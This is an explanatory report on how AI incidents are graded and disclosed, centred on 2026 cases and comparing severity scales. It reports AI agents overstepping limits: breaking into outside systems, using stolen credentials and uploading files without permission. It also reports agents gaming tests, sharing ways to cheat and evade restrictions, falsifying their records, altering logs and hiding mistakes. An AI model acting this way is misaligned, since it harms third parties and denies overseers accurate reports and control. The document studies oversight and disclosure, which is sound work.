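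Whether staff underclassified the incident during those 24 days depends on what the alerts showed. A low severity label may have fitted the evidence if they showed only odd traffic between two internal machines, but not if they showed agents connecting to another company's servers. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, which includes both alerts. However, Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated the problem or whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew. Readers therefore can't tell from their report whether an early error was honest or careless.

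Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff should have decided whether each event counted as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notified the appropriate teams, then analysed whether any law required a report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the labels it gave to the two alerts. According to the framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level of capability because it couldn't rule this out. The framework doesn't include a similar rule for incidents.

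OpenAI publicly described the intrusion as severe from the start. In July a spokesperson called it "unprecedented" in a statement to Fortune (2026) and promised a technical report after the company's review. The scale emerged more slowly. By 31 July, House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) were also asking OpenAI about attacks on accounts at other services. The reports of late August revealed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Casar complained that OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested something far smaller. Those disclosures may have been honest but incomplete, like the first stage of a phased notification under the GDPR. But the GDPR requires a company to send the missing facts to an authority, while OpenAI could decide which facts to publish and when.

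### Why California required no report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. By contrast, OpenAI has called the intrusion its most severe model-driven activity of this kind so far (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

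Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, had been less certain in July. They ruled out three of SB 53's four categories because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was limited. The remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, applies only if several conditions are all met.

| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | What the August reports added |
|---|---|---|
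| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possibly, but nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did | Agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguably met, because the test measured hacking in a controlled environment | Nothing that changes the answer |
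| The deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to satisfy, because the event was remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage | About 700 agents had joined the attack |

The August reports make it much easier to show that the first condition was met. Snow testified 16 days before they appeared, so he classified the incident without some of the most relevant public evidence. His conclusion may still be right, because the last condition requires a "material" increase in the risk of a catastrophe, and the law doesn't say how large an increase that is. Better hacking skills increase the risk to some extent, but so do most improvements in AI models.

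KQED's simpler explanation is that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the law excludes deception only when an evaluation is designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would falsify their own records.

The reporting threshold is enough to explain why OpenAI did not report to California. On the state's reading, OpenAI had no deadline to meet, so a deadline can't have led it to choose a lower classification. There is no good reason to call its decision underclassification when the responsible agency agrees with it. New York and Illinois will use the same categories, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference.

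Arnold and Llerena object to the design of these laws because a report is supposed to start an investigation, but developers often need that investigation to tell whether a model was deceptive or what the event implies about future risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The German wiki

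In the spring of 2026, another group of OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents, apparently working on a web research test, used it as a message board to share answers, ways of cheating and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters broke the story with a group of outside researchers in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The dates up to July come from Willison's summary of the researchers' report.

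| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki. |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki. |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and cleans them up. |
| 16 to 22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits, then stop. |
| 1 to 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits. |
| Late August | The outside researchers find the posts. |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish. |
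| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident. |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has sent it an incident report. |

The date OpenAI found out about the wiki is missing. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials learned of it weeks before the story appeared and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The outside researchers also noticed that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site after the episode, which supports the claim that somebody at the company knew. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If it did so because of the wiki, somebody knew in June, but it may have shut them down because the test had ended.

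Before publication, OpenAI told the journalists that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen, that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, and that it had disclosed relevant incidents. Four people had said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation of such activity. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but that denial didn't cover the claim that officials had known for weeks. After OpenAI confirmed the incident, Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that the company had not immediately answered questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

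*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) describes executives pressuring employees to keep quiet. The text of 4 September contains only the less serious allegation of resistance to a wider investigation.

OpenAI labelled the wiki case "misalignment", the industry's word for AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It compared the case to examples it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The severity of the case was debatable. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes later Reuters reporting on more than ten other websites where agents had left messages. That activity was closer to spam than to hacking, and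 OpenAI said its wider review had found nothing as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face breach.

However, a dispute over severity doesn't explain OpenAI's answers to Congress, because the company could have answered without deciding whether any event was serious. On 10 August, Casar and dozens of other members asked OpenAI how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, and how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary. According to Casar, the company's 31 August reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but neither described nor counted them. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case five days later, but if Reuters's sources are right, officials already knew about it when the company replied.

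This is the best evidence of reluctance to disclose in any of the 2026 cases, though it relies on anonymous sources for the date. It isn't evidence of underclassification, because a company can withhold an incident that its staff classified correctly.

### An EU report without a date

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that nobody had explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

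The reporting duty most likely to apply is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which would give it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 days to report serious harm to rights or property. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. A volunteer had to delete a great many posts, but this hardly counts as serious harm to property.

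The missing date matters. Suppose officials learned of the wiki on 14 August, three weeks before the story appeared. The five-day limit would then have ended on 19 August and the 15-day limit on 29 August. If OpenAI filed on 18 August, it told the regulator promptly while saying nothing in public, but if it filed on 5 September, the press probably prompted the report.

OpenAI may have filed even though it doubted that the wiki case was a serious incident. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while one more report costs a company that large very little. Under the cost model, an organisation in that position reports any incident that might be serious. If that is what happened, this is the only 2026 case in which a reporting duty seems to have led an organisation to give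 an incident a higher severity label.

The duty may not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web explains that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part, so this argument may not apply to every agent involved. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said publicly whether it also applies to the agents on the wiki.

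### Two days for one case and weeks for the other

If Reuters's sources are right, OpenAI took two days to announce its role in the Hugging Face breach and weeks to acknowledge the wiki posts. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, and Hugging Face's staff were presumably still studying what the agents had done. Silence would have gained OpenAI little time and made the eventual discovery more damaging. By contrast, the wiki's moderator had treated the posts as a nuisance to clean up, and no outsider had publicly linked them to OpenAI. In the cost model, the probability that someone discovers an omission (q) was close to 100% in July and much lower in August.

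Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public websites. But it had been there since May, and the researchers found it only because they looked for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. Even with more than 15,000 posts, a company could have expected them to escape wider attention on a largely forgotten site.

The two cases also differed in severity, so the comparison doesn't prove that exposure caused the difference in disclosure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and reached private data, while those on the wiki mostly wrote messages. A company that ranked the two honestly by severity would also have announced the intrusion first and might have disclosed the wiki incident later.

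On 20 July, a day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED mentions no outsider who had complained about the incident, so it is some evidence that OpenAI disclosed more than what others had exposed. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI had discovered the Hugging Face attack the day before and could expect questions about similar failures.

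Short deadlines do not explain the difference well. No US law required a report of either case, and the EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, while OpenAI apparently said nothing about the wiki for weeks. Another day or two would not have helped OpenAI much, as it would not have helped Booking.com in the Dutch case.

How OpenAI separated the incidents may have mattered more. It treated the wiki and Hugging Face incidents as unrelated, so a report on one didn't have to mention the other. This is defensible because the agents were working on different tests, but both groups of agents had improvised message boards within days of each other in May, and readers of the August reports would have wanted to know that. The outside investigators would have struggled to make the connection, since the period they examined began four days after the wiki's busiest week ended. According to Casar, METR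 listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents, the earliest from April. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

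At least three months passed between the earliest incident and the first disclosure. The most likely reason is late detection, because Anthropic would have had less need to search old test runs if its staff had recognised the incidents at the time. Even if that search found all four incidents, they amount to about one in 35,000 runs, so staff were unlikely to come across them by chance. But Anthropic hasn't ruled out that it knew of other incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the company didn't tell Congress how often an internal model had acted outside its authorised container in the past year, or whether it had disclosed any of those events to a government body, the people affected or the public.

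Anthropic classified its models' behaviour as misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. If the models concealed nothing and nobody was hurt, California's SB 53 didn't require a report, regardless of how many companies the models broke into.

In July, KQED cautioned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers didn't mean they had had no similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* appeared in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September. Meta and Google confirmed the events. A researcher who judged developers' safety records in July by counting disclosures would have ranked the two that had disclosed incidents as the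 worst.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment when it confirmed the wiki case. Eleven days later, on 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six more incidents. In several, models hid mistakes or tried to cover up cheating. In others, they uploaded files to public websites without permission or searched for other people's credentials.

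OpenAI writes that it observed these behaviours in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that incident. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents and that its models had advanced faster than expected. Late detection may therefore explain some of the silence, but not the weeks after officials had reportedly learned of the wiki.

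Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details.

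The framework favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and the first six reports suggest that OpenAI intends to include events that did little or no visible damage. This threshold is much lower than SB 53's, and it removes one reason to give an incident a low severity label, because an incident no longer has to look dangerous to qualify for disclosure.

The choice of track now partly serves as a severity label, because it determines how long OpenAI has to disclose an incident. The Hugging Face and wiki cases both involved third parties, so both could have gone on the slowest track. If such cases do, the fixed deadlines would apply mainly to incidents that stay inside OpenAI, where no outsider needs a warning. An initial notice could warn outsiders sooner, but the framework makes it optional.

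The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI applies it to itself. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. If Reuters's sources are right, the people who kept quiet in the wiki case were already company officials, so such an appeal might have changed nothing.

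## Why is the severity of an AI failure hard to judge in the first days?

Anyone outside OpenAI who graded the severity of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 did so without knowing that about 700 agents had joined it. After any cyberattack, staff may not know at first how many people it affects. AI failures add questions that take longer to answer, and most AI incident scales have no good way to record that an answer is not yet known.

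### Did the AI system cause the harm?

In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doesn't count this as AI harm, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. This difference in cause wasn't yet clear on the first day, when each case was simply a crash involving an automated vehicle.

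US accident investigators took 20 months to determine the probable cause of the Uber crash. Their preliminary report, after two months, described the software's failure. Their final report, in November 2019, gave the probable cause as the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. CSET's classification can still be right, because it requires only that the harm would not have happened without the AI's behaviour. A company with 15 days to report would have had to judge the incident before either report existed.

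The evidence is often split between people who don't know of each other. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see its model help someone make a weapon but can't see what happens next, while those who see the injuries don't know a model was involved. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain. They compare this with the reporting of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the US, where one central system supplies most reports but at least ten others contribute.

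### Can anyone reproduce it?

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, warns that an error that occurs 30% of the time can look minor in spot checks and still be a major failure at scale. An engineer who tries the input three times has a 34% chance of seeing no error, but 10,000 such requests a day would give users about 3,000 bad answers.

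The rarer a failure is, the more attempts an investigator needs to reproduce it. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 1% of the time, she needs about 300 attempts. Anthropic's four intrusions occurred at a rate of about one in 35,000 test runs, so she would need more than 100,000 runs to have the same chance of seeing one.

Anthropic had a less dangerous problem of this kind in August 2025, when users complained that its Claude models were giving poor answers. The company traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it started on 5 August, and 16% in its worst hour on 31 August. Another appeared or disappeared depending on details such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic published its explanation in mid-September, about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

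An agent's failure is even harder to reproduce, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the websites, files and other agents it came across. Without a full log of its activity, engineers may be unable to recreate the situation.

### How far has it spread, and is it still going on?

Thousands of users, acting independently, used the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. Someone who reviewed only the first complaint would therefore have rated the incident too low. If a reviewer had waited 24 hours for better data, users would have made about 160,000 more images in that time at the peak rate.

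Some harms have no clear start date, which makes any reporting deadline hard to apply. OpenAI has estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot, and it could take researchers years to establish how many the chatbot made worse.

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer has no way to count the copies. It also can't switch them off, as it can with its own service, where it can stop a failure within minutes.

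### A bug, misuse or the model's own aims

In one case that Gomez and colleagues study, an AI coding agent proposed a change to a piece of software. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and attacked him publicly. The researchers could not identify the agent's operator or the underlying model. The maintainer would have seen the same behaviour whether the operator told the agent to retaliate or the model did so unprompted. The first would be one person's misuse of a tool, but the second would be much more serious because every other copy of the model might do the same.

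Even with full access, investigators need time to tell these explanations apart. According to Globaia, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts, including their raw reasoning. They could start only once OpenAI knew the agents were its own. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria, partly because staff can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident. California's deception category does depend on intent.

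Ordinary cyberattacks raise some of the same questions, but usually in an easier form.

| Question | What usually settles it | In an ordinary cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system cause the harm? | The developer's logs combined with evidence from victims | Usually easier, because the theft or outage is itself the harm that staff have to grade |
| Can anyone reproduce it? | Many runs under the same conditions | Rarely a problem, except with intermittent faults |
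| How many people or copies does it affect? | Usage logs and outside reports | Just as hard |
| Is the harm still building? | Monitoring, where the developer controls the system | Just as hard while the intruder may still be inside |
| Bug, misuse or the model's own aims? | Transcripts and experiments on the model | Staff may not know who the attacker is, but needn't ask what their own software wanted |

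### The OECD: five categories and no field for doubt

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates harm that has happened from harm that could happen. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies, and it is a disaster if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss, is a hazard, and one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster is a serious hazard.

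This improves on the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because staff can grade a dangerous event before anyone has been hurt. But they still have to know whether harm has occurred. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for a report, seven of them mandatory. Severity is mandatory and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, but there is no field for how confident the reporter is. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether a wrong prediction injured a patient must choose between "hazard" and "incident", or explain itself under "other". Neither paper reports a test of whether two people would choose the same category.

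The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model rates an event's severity when the monitor adds it, and the monitor collects further articles on the event for only four days. Its entry on the Hugging Face intrusion, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, gives the rating "AI incident", with no level of confidence, on the grounds that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether a website for sharing models is critical infrastructure, and the entry itself lists the harm as economic and reputational.

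### CSET: one failure, three labels

Hoffmann and Frase distinguish a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it could reasonably have occurred. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent. Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same fault leads to a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and a harm issue that is not a near miss if the junction is empty.

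An earlier CSET severity scale had five levels, from negligible to critical, plus "unclear". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the results for 100 incidents. Annotators couldn't tell in 44 of them whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred, yet they marked severity as unclear in just 16. At least 28 incidents therefore got a severity level even though the annotators couldn't tell whether the harm had occurred. The scale allows this because most of its levels also cover harm that "nearly" happened, so a single rating can mean either actual or potential harm.

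Its field for deaths is less precise, because annotators enter "false" if there is no evidence that anyone died. A case in which nobody looked for deaths can therefore get the same entry as one in which investigators ruled them out.

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, but the database does not record how often they agreed. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about physical ones. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the fans or the referee were harmed.

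### MIT: a measure of agreement between experts

MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's work and rates ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The ratings cover reported harm, direct or indirect, and the repository also records confidence in the classification. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the tracker's designers don't treat the levels as equivalent across types of harm. A company that wanted one overall label would have to decide for itself how a 3 for privacy compares with a 3 for physical injury.

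In a pilot study, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) asked two experts to rate ten incidents independently, using only the reports in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on severity of harm was only "fair", with a weighted kappa of 0.31. This statistic equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts agreed more closely on the risk categories of the EU AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56.

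This figure is rough because it comes from only two raters and ten incidents. Kappa can also be low when most ratings fall on one level, which is likely here because most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm. But incomplete reports are one probable reason for the disagreement, according to the study, and an engineer on the first night also has incomplete information. She has internal logs that the two experts lacked, but much less time. If two colleagues labelled the same incident differently that night, the disagreement alone would be weak evidence that either had understated its severity.

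Automating the labelling doesn't remove the problem. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement with each other was low. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent classifications 94% of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

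### Gomez and colleagues: escalation before harm

The criteria of Gomez and colleagues are meant to identify AI incidents that need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria, then decides whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. To be escalated for its severity and spread, an incident generally has to reach level 4 of 5 in severity and cross borders. Three kinds of event are exempt from this test because waiting for harm could take too long: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report any case of smallpox at once.

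When the criteria were tried on ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. Security researchers took less than three minutes to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm that occurred scored 2 to 3, but the harm an attacker could have done scored 4 to 5, so the incident led to an alert under the near-miss criterion.

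The criteria allow for different levels of confidence that AI was a cause, but a case that fails this first test is discarded before anyone checks it against the three urgent categories. One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. Discarding it may have been correct, since the accused already knew some toxicology. But a developer could also discard a case in which AI really did help with a weapon, if its role was still unproven in the first days.

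Severity isn't treated entirely consistently either. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 for any single type of harm, yet both count as escalated because their combined severity was high enough. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and they didn't measure how often that would happen. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the project, Gomez and Machado add that some legal thresholds are impractical to test under time pressure. Their example is the AI Act's "infringement of obligations" protecting fundamental rights, for which developers rarely have a testable definition in advance.

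| Scale | Levels | Actual or potential harm | Records confidence? | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster | Both, in separate categories | No | None reported |
| CSET, earlier scale | Negligible to critical, or unclear | Both, in one rating | Only as "unclear" | None reported |
| CSET framework | Harm event, harm issue, near miss; no severity levels | Both, kept apart | In practice, annotators can enter "maybe" for some questions | None reported |
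| MIT tracker | 1 to 5 for each of ten harms | Reported harm | Yes | Kappa of 0.31 |
| Gomez and colleagues | 1 to 5, then escalate, alert or discard | Both | Yes, for whether AI was a cause | None |

### What AI developers have published

Developers have published much less about their own scales. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents and assign severity levels to what it finds. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the top level. That level is for rare cases such as coherent scheming, in which the model pursues a hidden plan. Assigning it therefore depends partly on the model's aims, which are the hardest thing to establish quickly.

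In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information on a framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, though the company may have had an internal one. Developers describe individual incidents in the documents they release with new models, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR found many of them hard to grade because the public descriptions were so short. No leading developer appears to have published full criteria for its severity levels, so outsiders can't check whether staff applied them correctly.

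### How undiscovered harm gets a low label

Suppose a hospital group's AI assistant recommends double the correct dose to 2,000 patients over a weekend, and 20 of them become seriously ill during the following month. The hospital finds the error on Monday, before any doctor has connected an illness with it. In definitions that MIT FutureTech gave to experts, level 1 for physical harm covers "none to minor injuries", so the incident starts at level 1 on a scale of actual harm. Its rating rises only as doctors link each patient's illness to the error.

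On a scale of actual harm, Level 1 is the correct rating for an incident with no known injuries, even though the evidence already includes 2,000 double doses. On a scale of potential harm, the same evidence would support a high rating on Monday. Rating actual harm also rewards a hospital that doesn't call its patients, because it finds fewer injuries.

Potential harm is also hard to judge, because a pessimist can imagine almost any AI failure leading to a death, and the OECD's word "plausibly" leaves a lot up to whoever chooses the label. Actual harm is better for statistics compiled a year later, when most of the facts are known. It is a poor basis for a decision that staff have to make in three days, but it decides most cases under the AI Act and California's SB 53.

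### Two scales built for revision

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ranks incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. Analysts answer questions about eight aspects of an incident, including its effect on services, the data lost, the attacker, the difficulty of recovery and the potential impact. They combine the answers in a weighted average to get a score from 0 to 100, which sets a priority level from baseline to emergency. CISA's related guidelines for federal agencies include the answer "suspected but not identified" for data loss, so an agency that suspects a theft but has no proof doesn't have to enter "no impact". Analysts can recalculate the score when an answer changes. Because the score is an average, an incident with one alarming answer and seven mild ones can still score low.

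The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events can be rated for radiation released, damage inside the plant or failure of safety systems. A near miss that harmed nobody can reach level 3 for failure of safety systems alone. Countries can publish a provisional rating and correct it later.

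Japan's nuclear regulator twice raised its severity rating for the Fukushima Daiichi accident after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the plant. It rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March and raised it to 5 on 18 March, with separate ratings for three reactors. On 12 April it treated them as a single accident and raised the rating to 7, the same as Chernobyl's. By then it had an estimate of the total radiation released, which was far above the threshold for level 7.

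The early severity ratings of the Fukushima nuclear accident were too low, but it is hard to say how much of the error was avoidable. Japan's regulator had little direct data because the tsunami had cut power to instruments at the plant. But France's nuclear regulator, despite being far from the plant, publicly rated the accident at level 6 on 15 March. Japan's regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave it a reason to prefer a lower rating.

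The low rating did less harm because the emergency response didn't depend on it. On the evening of 12 March, when the provisional rating was still 4, Japan ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave.

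## How should a severity rubric treat an incident whose facts are still unclear?

Japan evacuated the area around Fukushima Daiichi without waiting for a final severity rating. A company can build its severity rubric on the same principle. Staff may leave the label open until they have the facts, but they decide within hours whether to send an early warning, and they base that decision on the chance that the incident is serious. Such a rubric could have six steps:

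1. Record separately the harm that staff have observed, the harm that could credibly follow, and how confident they are about each.
2. Check the incident against a short list of triggers that staff can observe at once, such as an AI agent's access to an outside system or a gap in its logs.
3. Estimate the probability of each severity level, and send an early warning if the serious levels together reach a figure that the company fixed in advance.
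4. Mark the rating as provisional and set a time to review it.
5. Write down the reasons for any downgrade.
6. Have someone outside the product team rate the incident too.

This rubric is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Several of its steps copy established practice, mostly from emergency medicine, where staff must also grade cases quickly and researchers can check afterwards how often the grades were right.

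### Error rates that emergency medicine accepts

Ambulance crews have a few minutes to decide whether an injured person needs a trauma centre (a hospital equipped for severe injuries) or can go to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the US targets: crews should take at most 5% of seriously injured patients to an ordinary hospital (under-triage) and at most 35% of the others to a trauma centre (over-triage). The limit on under-triage is stricter because a missed injury can kill the patient, while an unneeded trip wastes the trauma centre's time.

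Real systems rarely meet both targets. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022) reviewed 17 studies. In one sample, crews had under-triaged 33.8% of the seriously injured and over-triaged 12.2% of the others. Strict use of a slightly newer version of the criteria would have cut under-triage to 8.9% but raised over-triage to 64.2%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients are seriously injured, strict use would find 25 more of them and cause about 470 more unneeded trips, or 19 for each extra patient found. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* notes that the Dutch ceiling for under-triage is 10%, twice the US figure, and that no inclusive trauma system meets either ceiling with acceptable over-triage.

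A published target is useful even when it is missed, because everyone can see which error is too common and debate which trade-offs are worth making to reduce it. A company could set such a target for severity labels, for example that at most 5% of incidents that prove serious go without an early warning.

The target has to be a share of the serious incidents, not of all incidents. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covered 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits but recognised only 66% of critically ill patients. A company with 1,000 incidents a year, ten of them serious, could miss all ten and still report an error rate of 1%. With so few serious incidents, it also could not tell from a single year's data whether it had met a 5% target, so it would have to combine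 several years or share data with other companies.

### Three entries instead of one label

In an earlier example, a hospital group's AI assistant doubled the doses of 2,000 patients. Under the first step of the rubric, staff would enter "no known injuries" as observed harm and "serious illness or death" as potential harm. They would record high confidence that the doses were wrong and low confidence about the patients' condition. Unlike a single label of 1 or 4, this entry would show anyone who read it on Monday why the case was urgent and that the next step was to call the patients.

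The MIT AI Incident Tracker already records severity and confidence separately, in far more detail than the rubric does. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the tracker's data with 30 severity ratings for every incident. Researchers studying an incident later can fill in that many, but an engineer on call can't, so the rubric has only three entries for her to fill in.

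Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether potential harm counts, but a company that records both actual and potential harm can answer an authority that uses either definition. Sidhu and colleagues list another open problem, which is whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. The record should therefore link incidents that may share a cause, so that staff assess their potential harm together.

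"Credible" needs a limit, or staff will either imagine catastrophes or leave the field empty. A reasonable test is whether they can name each step between what they have seen and the harm. "The agent could edit the dosing table, and nurses follow the table" passes. The entry should also describe who is exposed. Gomez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reinforces delusions poses a different risk to a user who already has psychosis, yet existing severity scales don't adjust for this.

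### Triggers that staff can see at once

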